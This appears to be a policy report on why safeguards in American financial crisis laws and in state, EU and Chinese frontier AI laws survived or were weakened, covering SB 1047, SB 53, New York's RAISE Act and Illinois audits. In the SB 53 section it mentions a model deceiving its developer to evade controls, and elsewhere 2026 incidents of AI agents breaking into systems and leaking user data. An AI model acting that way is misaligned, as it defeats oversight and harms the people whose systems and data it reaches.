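She developed the idea in later work. In the version The Regulatory Review described in 2018, the law would set the review's criteria in advance, and the review would take place after five to six years.

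Romano's general theory is an "Iron Law" of American financial regulation, which she summarizes in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*. She argues that Congress legislates in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong, and so adopts ready-made solutions that often fit the problem badly. The resulting laws contain mistakes, partly because markets keep changing, and the mistakes are hard to correct because opponents can block a bill at so many points in the American system. Regulation therefore increases after each crisis and rarely decreases. Her main example is the Glass-Steagall Act, a Depression-era law that separated ordinary banks from investment banks and took more than 60 years to repeal. *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (Romano and Levin, 2021), which she wrote with the ecologist Simon Levin, presents expiry dates as a way for the law to adapt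 as markets do.

### Coffee's regulatory sine curve

Coffee accepts that crisis laws contain mistakes, but he thinks the alternative to a crisis law is usually no law. He starts from the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 20 banks $50 million each and saves 100 million depositors $20 each. The rule is worth having, since it saves $2 billion and costs $1 billion. But each bank would spend a few million dollars to defeat it, while few depositors would write a letter to save $20.

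Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, describes a cycle that he calls the regulatory sine curve, after the wave that rises and falls at regular intervals:

1. In ordinary times, organized financial companies get their way over scattered investors.
2. A crisis angers the public, and ambitious politicians take on the work of organizing it.
3. Congress passes a reform.
4. Attention fades. Agencies write weaker rules than the law allows, or none, and enforce them halfheartedly.
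5. Congress amends or repeals parts of the law, and the industry regains its influence.

The rules on bankers' bonuses are his clearest example. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still paid $5.33 billion in bonuses. Many economists thought these bonuses had encouraged reckless risks, because bankers collected the money before the losses appeared. Section 956 of Dodd-Frank told six agencies to restrict such pay. Coffee (2018) recounts in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* that the agencies' 2011 draft would have let each large bank's board decide which traders the limits covered. The banks resisted even this. The agencies never adopted that draft or a second one in 2016, and the Trump administration shelved the project. Some of the agencies proposed the 2016 text again in 2024, but the law requires all six to act together and the Federal Reserve did not join them. Section 956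 is still in the statute but has not restricted any banker's pay.

Coffee also objects to expiry dates, warning that financial companies could capture the review process, according to The Regulatory Review. An expiry date also reverses the advantage that existing law has in the American system. Opponents of a permanent rule need both chambers and usually the president to remove it, but if the rule expires, they only need to block its renewal in one chamber. Repeated renewal votes put even a popular rule at risk. If it has an 80 percent chance of renewal every five years, its chance of lasting through three renewals is about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

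A sunset clause is more dangerous for a rule that protects investors or bank customers than for one a powerful agency wants to keep. Supporters of expiry dates can cite the USA PATRIOT Act, because most of its surveillance powers survived their deadlines, but the Justice Department lobbied to keep those powers. Investors and bank customers have no comparable ally. This matters for AI because a 2026 House draft contains a three-year expiry. A compulsory review without automatic expiry would avoid much of the danger, though Congress could ignore the review, as it often ignores reports.

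A third view is that crises are a bad time to tighten financial rules even if the rules are good. Banks lend less after a crash, and stricter limits can make them lend less still, just when businesses need credit to recover. *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (2013) therefore recommends tightening rules in a boom and relaxing them in a slump. This makes economic sense, but legislators rarely do it. Coffee's cycle suggests that this is because voters are making money in a boom and the industry is at its strongest.

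### Sarbanes-Oxley after two decades

Romano predicts that the mistakes in a crisis law will persist, while Coffee predicts that Congress will soon correct them and then weaken the law's useful parts too.

The most expensive part of Sarbanes-Oxley was section 404(b), which required auditors to "attest to" managers' own assessment of internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. In 2004 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the act created to supervise auditors, interpreted this as requiring a full audit of the controls. Coffee agrees that this was too costly for small companies. The board relaxed its standard within about three years. Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies in 2010 and gave many newly listed ones a temporary exemption in 2012.

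So the costliest mistake was corrected quickly, as Coffee would expect. Romano considered the loan ban the plainest mistake of all, but it is still law. It probably survived because companies can pay executives in other ways, so the ban costs them little. Section 404(b) cost them a great deal every year, so they lobbied against it. Congress corrected the provision that organized groups found expensive, which was not necessarily the one with the weakest evidence.

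In *SOX After Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in 2014 and found the Sarbanes-Oxley Act largely intact, apart from the changes to section 404. Companies' financial reports seemed to have improved, and the act's costs had fallen over time. But they could not tell how much of the improvement the act had caused, because it applied to every large American company at about the same time, and they reached no conclusion on whether its benefits exceeded its costs. They considered a full cost-benefit analysis of financial rules still an aspiration.

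In a 2010 study, Peter Iliev avoided part of the problem by comparing companies whose publicly traded shares were worth just over $75 million with companies just under that line. Those under it did not yet have to comply with section 404, but the two groups should have been similar in most other ways. The companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, which suggests that the rule worked, but complying also reduced their market value. These results apply only to small companies, for which the fixed costs of an audit were heaviest.

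The act still has opponents. At a House hearing in June 2025, Cunningham (2025) supported a bill to loosen the audit requirement in section 404(b) for companies with low revenue, and argued that the requirement should depend on a company's risk instead of its size. That year the House also passed a budget bill that would have abolished the accounting oversight board. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that this provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the board survived.

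### Dodd-Frank as attention faded

Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to write hundreds of rules, which gave banks many more chances to resist. Three of its provisions followed different paths.

The first concerned swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something uncertain, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Section 716 required banks to move some of their swaps trading into separate companies that could not rely on federal deposit insurance or emergency loans. In December 2014 Congress repealed most of it through a clause in a must-pass spending bill. Regulators had given large banks until July 2015 to comply, so the main part of the rule never applied to them. The New York Times reported in 2013 that Citigroup's suggestions accounted for more than 70 of the 85 lines in an earlier version of the repeal.

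Experts had never agreed on the rule, so its repeal was not simply a victory for lobbyists. In 2010 Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, and Sheila Bair, who headed the agency that insures bank deposits, had opposed the rule. They feared it would push risky trading into places where regulators had less control. Thomas Hoenig, a later official at Bair's agency, opposed the repeal. Congress held no separate debate on the repeal where they could have compared their reasons.

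The other two provisions were closely connected. Dodd-Frank set stricter rules for banks with more than $50 billion in assets, on the theory that the failure of a large bank can bring down others. It also required stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left to keep lending. Coffee thinks these tests may have been the most useful part of the law.

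In 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion, which freed about two dozen banks from the automatic requirements. The Senate passed the change 67 to 31, with 17 members of the Democratic caucus in favor. Banks below the new threshold no longer had to run their own stress tests. The Federal Reserve could still impose stricter rules on any bank above $100 billion, and had to test these banks periodically. Coffee conceded that $50 billion had probably been too low, but suspected that $250 billion was too high. He pointed out that Countrywide, the mortgage lender that did much to cause the 2008 crisis, had been between the two in size.

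Silicon Valley Bank was also between the old and new thresholds. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the threshold. The bank had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, much of it in long-term bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next morning. Signature Bank, with about $110 billion in assets, failed two days later. The government guaranteed all deposits at both banks because it feared that the panic would spread, a danger that the 2018 law had assumed banks of their size did not pose.

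It is less certain that the old rules would have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve's own review in April 2023 concluded that the weaker rules and less assertive supervision had contributed to the failure. The liquidity rule that applied before 2019 would have given a clear warning, because the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the cash and easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17 percent short by February 2023. The stress tests would probably have been less useful, because the Federal Reserve's main scenario in 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall. Supervisors had also found many of the bank's problems but were slow to make it fix them.

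The 2018 law was not solely responsible, either, because it let the Federal Reserve keep strict rules for banks of this size, and the Fed chose in 2019 to relax most of them. By the end of 2024, Congress had passed no major banking law in response to the failures, and regulators had said they would soften their proposal for stricter capital rules after the banks campaigned against it.

All of this fits Coffee's 2012 prediction well, but he may exaggerate how completely the industry wins. In *After Dodd-Frank*, Ziegler and Woolley (2015) studied how agencies wrote the rules on derivatives, including swaps, and on risks to the whole financial system. They found that several small organizations had joined other groups in a "stability alliance" that kept the industry from dominating as much as it had after earlier reforms. Coffee accepts that the remaining rules are clearly better than those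 before the crisis.

### Evidence from other laws

Two financial statutes are too few to show how long laws last in general. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed American reforms meant to benefit the general public at the expense of organized groups. He found that a reform lasts if it changes the politics around it, for example by abolishing an institution that could reverse it or by giving companies a reason to invest in the new system.

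Airline deregulation is one of his successes. Congress ended federal control of fares and routes in 1978 and abolished the agency in charge of it. Airlines then built large hub airports and reorganized their business around the new freedom, so few had reason to bring the old system back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 changed much less. It removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but the committees that had created those breaks kept their power, and the groups that wanted them still existed. Congress soon began adding new tax breaks and raising rates again.

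Another of his cases shows that laws made without a crisis can fail too. In 1988, after a long debate and with support from both parties, Congress gave Medicare patients better protection against very large medical bills. Older Americans had to pay for it themselves, and wealthier ones objected to the new charge. The House, which had passed the law 328 to 72, voted 360 to 66 to repeal it in October 1989, before most of the benefits had begun.

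Patashnik chose his cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often reforms fail. Other researchers have used larger samples and survival analysis, the method doctors use to study how long patients live after a treatment. For each year, they estimate the chance that a law or program that has lasted until then will end or change, and compare this chance under different conditions.

In a 2008 article, Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan applied this method to major American laws enacted since the 1950s, measuring how long each lasted before a significant amendment. They reported that laws passed under divided government, when no party controlled both Congress and the presidency, tended to be amended sooner. One explanation is that both sides accept compromises they dislike and try to change them later. An amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so these results show more about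 how stable laws are than about whether safeguards survive.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003, using annual spending to see when Congress cut or ended each one. They reported in 2010 that programs were more likely to be cut or ended when the parties' shares of seats in Congress had changed since the program began. This suggests that new members feel less attached to programs their opponents created. Spending is a good measure for a grant program but a poor one for a safety rule, which costs the government little and can become useless without a budget change.

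Government agencies are also less permanent than people often assume. David Lewis found in 2002 that 62 percent of the agencies created since 1946 had been terminated by 1997, and that the risk rose when a hostile administration took office. So Romano's belief that mistakes are almost impossible to remove looks too strong, though many of the terminated agencies were small and had no statute to protect them.

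*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) helps explain why support can collapse so fast. It argues that many kinds of events lead to financial laws, and that the coalitions sponsors have to assemble to pass them are so precise that they rarely last. Some break up while Congress is still debating the bill.

### How much does speed explain?

Haste probably causes some bad drafting. The loan ban is the best example, since a single committee hearing would have exposed the objections to it. Other mistakes that critics blame on haste have different causes. An expert board wrote the costly standard for section 404(b) two years after the vote, with plenty of time to consult. Congress set the $50 billion threshold in a law it passed 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, following many hearings and a formal conference between the two chambers.

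Speed explains even less about which laws last. The Senate passed Sarbanes-Oxley in days, and the law is mostly intact more than 20 years later. Dodd-Frank took far longer, and Congress removed one of its rules within five years and weakened others within eight. The Medicare law passed slowly and was popular in Congress, but it lasted about 17 months. None of the large studies compared hurried laws with slow ones, so speed could still have a small effect.

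A change of government better explains some of these losses. It ended the work on bankers' bonuses and made the 2018 law possible. Coffee thought Europe had kept its own banking rules after 2008 because no single election can change who runs the European Union. The EU's hurried cuts to sustainability reporting in 2025 suggest that this protection has limits. But a change of government can't explain the end of the swaps rule, because President Barack Obama signed both the rule and its repeal.

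The most consistent difference between rules that last and rules that don't is whether a well-funded, organized group benefits from keeping them. Auditing firms had opposed parts of Sarbanes-Oxley, but they then earned large fees from the audits that section 404(b) required, which gave them a reason to defend the requirement. Nobody earned fees from the swaps rule or from strict treatment of medium-sized banks. The same could be true of AI safeguards. A law that requires third-party audits would create firms that depend on it for income, while incident reporting would mostly benefit people who don't know that it has protected them.

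## What survived in the American states' frontier AI laws?

The states have returned to the same proposals several times in three years, so readers can trace each safeguard from one bill to the next. In August 2024 California's legislature voted to require yearly audits of AI developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A narrower California bill became law in 2025 without the audits. In July 2026 Illinois made audits compulsory, starting in 2028. Once such a requirement is law, auditing firms might defend it because developers have to hire them.

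### What S.B. 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote S.B. 1047 in early 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to models made by giving one of these a large amount of further training at a cost above $10 million.

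Before training began, the developer had to protect the model from theft, write a safety framework, and be able to shut the model down promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. It did not include copies that other people had downloaded to their own machines, so it would have done little about models published for anyone to run. The framework had to describe when the developer would order a shutdown. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that relied on the model.

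Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this ban was substantive regulation and most of the other duties were process regulation.

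The bill required the developer to take "reasonable care" to prevent these harms. This is the usual standard in American accident law, and it depends on what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. To help decide that, the bill let courts compare a developer's safety framework with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Casper and colleagues did not find this power anywhere in their comparison, although both chambers of California's legislature had voted for it in August 2024.

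From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The developer would have had to publish the auditor's report, removing only trade secrets and other sensitive details, show the attorney general the full version on request, and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

Cloud companies that operated large computing clusters also had to check any customer who wanted enough computing power to train a covered model. They had to record who the customer was and how it was paying, and assess whether it planned to train such a model. Officials could have used these records to find a developer that had not come forward. The companies also had to be able to shut off the customer's machines.

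If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computation used in training, or 30 percent for later violations. If that computation cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

### The August 2024 amendments and the veto

The bill had been stricter in the spring. The version in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) would have created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers. In a letter about the bill, Anthropic asked legislators to remove or change several provisions, including "broad pre-harm enforcement," which would have let the state act against a company with an inadequate safety plan before any harm occurred.

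Wiener announced major amendments on August 15. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, goes through them one by one. He was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, so he had a reason to present the changes as clarifications. Several plainly weakened it:

- Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent danger.
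- An existing state agency took over the main duties of the Frontier Model Division, supervised by a nine-member board.
- Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.
- The bill stopped naming shutdown and deletion of a model as remedies that a court could order.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

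An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, concluded that the change to "reasonable care" probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain, because courts have applied that standard for hundreds of years. Other amendments strengthened the bill. The state's rules for auditors became binding, auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face penalties, and developers had to publish documents they would previously have sent only to the division. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly.

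The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, and the Senate passed it the next day by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to the bill's scope, arguing that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous as the largest ones and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, but he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted."

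The message contains no specific objection to audits, shutdown duties or incident reports, so it doesn't explain why only some of them reappeared in the next law.

### The California Report

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three people to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and took comments on it. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can estimate such risks reliably.

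Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17. They took no position on any bill, and they answered Newsom's demand for evidence by defining evidence broadly. They argued that legislators should consider simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, as well as harms that have already happened. Under this definition, California could act before an accident.

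The group summarized its approach as "trust but verify." It wanted companies to publish information about their models and safety practices, and outsiders to be able to check it. The report recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, collecting reports of harm after a model's release, and revising the law's thresholds as technology changes. Its eight principles do not mention shutdown requirements, checks on cloud customers, or a ban on releasing dangerous models.

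### How closely S.B. 53 follows the report

Wiener introduced S.B. 53 in January 2025. At first it contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. On July 8, three weeks after the report appeared, he added the safety duties.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records what the committee proposed to add to the bill at its July 16 hearing. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down their models, but they would not have been required to have that ability. They would also have needed yearly outside audits, which the committee's staff described as a way to carry out the working group's advice. The audits would have begun only in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The law Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, included neither provision.

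The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) otherwise follows the report closely and copies some of its sentences. One of the report's principles begins, "Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing are key instruments." The act repeats this sentence in its findings but omits "third-party evaluations."

S.B. 53 puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how much outside evaluators were involved. The act doesn't set a minimum standard for the framework, so a company could comply by following a weak one. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue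 for any company above the threshold.

Smaller companies have lighter duties. A startup with $80 million in revenue that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. It would not need a safety framework or face the act's civil penalties for failing to publish or report.

These thresholds are surprising after the veto, because Newsom had criticized S.B. 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models. S.B. 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and adds a revenue test. The working group may have persuaded him that imperfect thresholds are necessary, or the strength of the duties may always have mattered more to him than their scope.

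### Changes in the definitions

Some safeguards in S.B. 53 kept their names but covered less. The July version was already milder than S.B. 1047, and most later changes made it milder still.

| Provision | S.B. 53 in July 2025 | S.B. 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed for the main duties | $100 million, as the committee proposed | $500 million |
| Size of a catastrophe | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or $1 billion |
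| Theft of a model | Reportable | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Developer publishes its assessments | Developer sends summaries to the state in confidence |
| Special whistleblower protection | All employees, and outside firms that work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents |
| Updating who counts as a large developer | Attorney general can change the definition | A state department makes recommendations to the legislature |

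The change to the rule on reporting theft is especially important. Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a model that can plan cyberattacks but hasn't used it yet. Under S.B. 1047, the developer would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under S.B. 53, the developer doesn't have to report the theft alone, because nobody has been hurt. If the thieves later use the model and people die, the developer must report it, but by then it is too late for the state to prepare.

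S.B. 53 covers some incidents that injure nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face would probably not count unless it met that test. Developers must report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

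### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still working on S.B. 53. The New York bill was closer to S.B. 1047 than to S.B. 53. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, and prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

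Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, as New York governors often do. The amended act, final by April 2026, no longer bans risky releases. It uses a revenue threshold of $500 million, as California does, and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers; S.B. 53 created no such office. The New York act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

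New York kept some stricter details. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, as S.B. 1047 would have required. Their frameworks must "describe in detail" how developers will test for catastrophic capabilities, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares the American state laws with Chinese and European rules. The final law does not require annual outside audits, although Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that New York was considering them.

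### A bill that died in Utah

Even a fairly modest bill could fail, as Utah's H.B. 286 did. The bill, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and protecting children. It would also have protected whistleblowers. A House committee approved it without a dissenting vote in early 2026. The White House then sent state legislators a letter opposing the bill, and it died that session.

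The letter probably contributed to the bill's failure, since the committee vote suggested little local opposition. That evidence isn't conclusive, because Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year and many bills run out of time. Utah's Republican leaders also had more reason to listen to a Republican president than did the Democrats who controlled the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois.

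### Why audits came back

From 2028, Illinois's S.B. 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit focused on catastrophic risk. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies they check. The law does not name an authority to decide which auditors qualify.

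California took nearly the opposite approach in September 2026. S.B. 813 lets a state agency designate organizations that show expertise, independence and documented methods for evaluating AI, and A.B. 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Illinois does require it but has no list of auditors, so the two states' laws could work well together if developers hire auditors designated in California for their Illinois audits.

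In May 2026, Connecticut set up a pilot program with up to five approved organizations that check companies. As an incentive, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. Virginia only commissioned a study of whether such organizations would be useful.

Kalkar and colleagues link the interest in outside checks to incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems or leaked users' information. These incidents may help explain California's laws of September 2026, but they explain Illinois's S.B. 315 less well. Illinois legislators were already considering annual audits in June 2025. Their regular session normally ends on May 31, so they had probably voted on the bill before the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Officials' alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 might have influenced them, but the audit proposal was older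 than that too.

Public opinion was also favorable. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if this slowed development. In another survey, by Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organizations, 67 percent had a positive impression of them, though most people had probably never thought about the subject.

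The practical objection to audits had also weakened. In 2025 the California committee wanted to wait until 2030 because there were so few auditors. By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies, and Anthropic had agreed with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation business. These commitments came too late to influence Illinois, but they suggest that auditors could be available by 2028.

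Kalkar and her colleagues work for evaluation organizations and could gain from more audits, but they argue that the new laws focus on rare catastrophes, neglect everyday harms, and still let companies control what evaluators can see and publish. Illinois's audit requirement is vulnerable because opponents have until 2028 to repeal it before any auditor has earned a fee from it.

### What was kept, weakened, dropped or restored

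| Safeguard | S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024 | S.B. 53, signed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required, with a standard of reasonable care | Required, with no minimum standard | Required | Kept but weakened |
| Capability tests | Required before release, with records that outsiders can use to repeat them | Developer describes its approach and summarizes the results | Developer describes its approach in detail | Weakened |
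| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | Weakened in California, kept in New York |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees who manage safety risks | No special protection | Weakened |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | Developer discloses how far outsiders took part in assessments | Not required | Dropped, then restored in Illinois from 2028 |
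| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Included | Absent | Removed by amendment | Dropped |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Absent | Absent | Dropped |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Absent | Absent | Dropped |
| Dedicated oversight body | Nine-member board | Absent | Office in an existing department | Dropped in California, restored in part in New York |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training computation cost, then 30 percent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |

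Companies may have worried more about legal risk than about direct expense. Under a ban on "unreasonable risk," a court could decide after an accident that a model should never have been released. A duty to publish a framework exposes a company to much less of this risk. Cost to developers doesn't explain every row. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually shut it down at little extra expense, and disclosing whether it can do so costs almost nothing, yet California dropped both duties. Yearly audits would also be affordable for a company with $500 million in revenue.

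Another explanation is that legislators kept what large companies already did. The findings in S.B. 53 support this by describing voluntary safety frameworks as an established practice among major developers. The law also lets a company meet its reporting duty with a system card, a document about a new model that many developers already published. Existing practice explains the frameworks and risk summaries well. It explains incident reports to the government less well, since these were not routine, and it can't explain why Illinois required audits.

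The safeguards that survived match expert endorsement more closely in California's law than in New York's or Illinois's. The working group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and all three became law in some form. California did not bring back the duties on shutdown, cloud customers and risky releases, which were missing from the group's principles. The group also supported third-party evaluation, but California left out a compulsory audit. Endorsement therefore seems to have helped proposals survive but did not guarantee that they would.

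It is also hard to know how much influence the experts had. Newsom chose the group's leaders and would decide whether to sign the next bill. Legislators may have followed the report because it persuaded them, or because they saw it as a guide to what he would accept. In both California and New York, the legislature voted to ban unreasonably risky releases, and the governor kept the ban from lasting. A proposal that passed the legislature still had to satisfy one person, the governor, who could hear from companies privately.

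Federal threats had mixed effects. They probably helped stop Utah's bill. New York's governor negotiated her amendments around the time of a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, but the order did not necessarily cause them. The amendments also brought the act closer to California's, which companies wanted because one set of rules is simpler to follow. Illinois passed a stricter law seven months after the order.

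Existing practice and the governors' preferences together explain most of what survived up to early 2026. They don't explain why audits returned. The better explanation is that supporters kept pushing for them until another state was willing to adopt them.

### Which of these laws were rushed?

No enacted law was rushed as a whole. S.B. 1047 had a committee hearing in April 2024, almost five months before the final vote. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists at least six amended versions between May and August. The last major changes were more hurried. The new text appeared on August 19, legislators amended it again on August 22, and the Assembly voted six days later.

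S.B. 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Its safety duties took only nine and a half weeks to pass the legislature. Wiener added them on July 8, after the Senate had first passed the bill, and the Senate approved the final version by 29 to 8 on September 13 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*, 2025). But two Assembly committees examined the bill in that time, and the legislature had debated similar duties the year before. The committee's staff had explained the addition of audits in a public analysis, and their late removal got less scrutiny.

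New York's amendments are the closest to rushed policy. The governor and legislative leaders settled the main terms in private after the committees had finished their work, so outside experts had little chance to comment before the deal. The legislature voted on the amendments in the following months, but the governor had already signed the act on the condition that they would pass.

S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405 began in early 2025, more than a year before they became law. Illinois had also been considering audits for at least a year. These states had time to consult, and their proposals were already well developed when the 2026 incidents occurred.

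## What survived in the European Union and China?

Like New York, the European Union settled its rules for frontier models in private, during overnight talks in December 2023. Unlike the American states, it then asked outside experts to write the details, which took them most of a year. China published strict draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and replaced them with milder ones three months later.

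### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, banning a few uses and setting strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing. It had no rules for models that could do many things. Companies that supplied models to others would only have had to "cooperate, as appropriate" with the businesses that built products on them, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a history of the negotiations.

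An EU law normally needs approval from both the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, and the elected European Parliament. In 2022 France chaired the Council and proposed extending some duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems. The Council adopted its position on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position left the details of the duties to a later decision by the Commission and exempted developers who forbade high-risk uses in their terms of service.

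Parliament was slower, which gave its members time to react to ChatGPT. Their text of June 14, 2023 put duties on the developers of the models themselves. Developers would have had to work with independent experts to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and would have had to document the risks they could not remove.

### The objection of November 2023

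In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report in Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The proposal would impose no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation* recounts that members of the European Parliament walked out of a meeting after governments asked to exempt these models.

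France had reversed its position in about 18 months. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) links the reversal to Mistral, a French AI company that raised 105 million euros in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been President Emmanuel Macron's minister for digital affairs, and he warned that the costs of complying with the act "could kill Mistral." Germany had a similar interest in Aleph Alpha, its own developer of large models. The timing supports this explanation, though much larger companies were lobbying too.

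The negotiators also had little time. Without a deal in December, the act would have slipped into 2024 and possibly past the European elections that June, according to The Next Web's *Inside the EU’s tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023). Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a compromise on November 28. Governments approved a revised negotiating mandate on December 1, as Agence Europe reported in *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement*. The final talks began on December 6, and negotiators provisionally settled the rules for general-purpose models within the first 22 hours. Breton (2023), the commissioner responsible for the act, wrote in *The European AI Act is here!* that the whole session took 37 hours.

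The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) preserves the Spanish text, so readers can compare it with the deal reached nine days later.

| Provision | Spanish compromise, November 28 | Deal on models, December 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation above which the strictest duties normally apply | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| At least 10,000 business users in the EU | A second trigger for the strictest duties | A criterion that officials may consider |
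| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with "systemic risk" |
| Openly published models | No exemption yet, but governments were asked whether they would accept one | Exempt from most duties unless they pose systemic risk |
| Independent experts in risk assessment, as Parliament wanted | Not required | Not required |

"Systemic risk" is the act's term for large-scale harm that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. Other developers mainly have to document their models and respect copyright.

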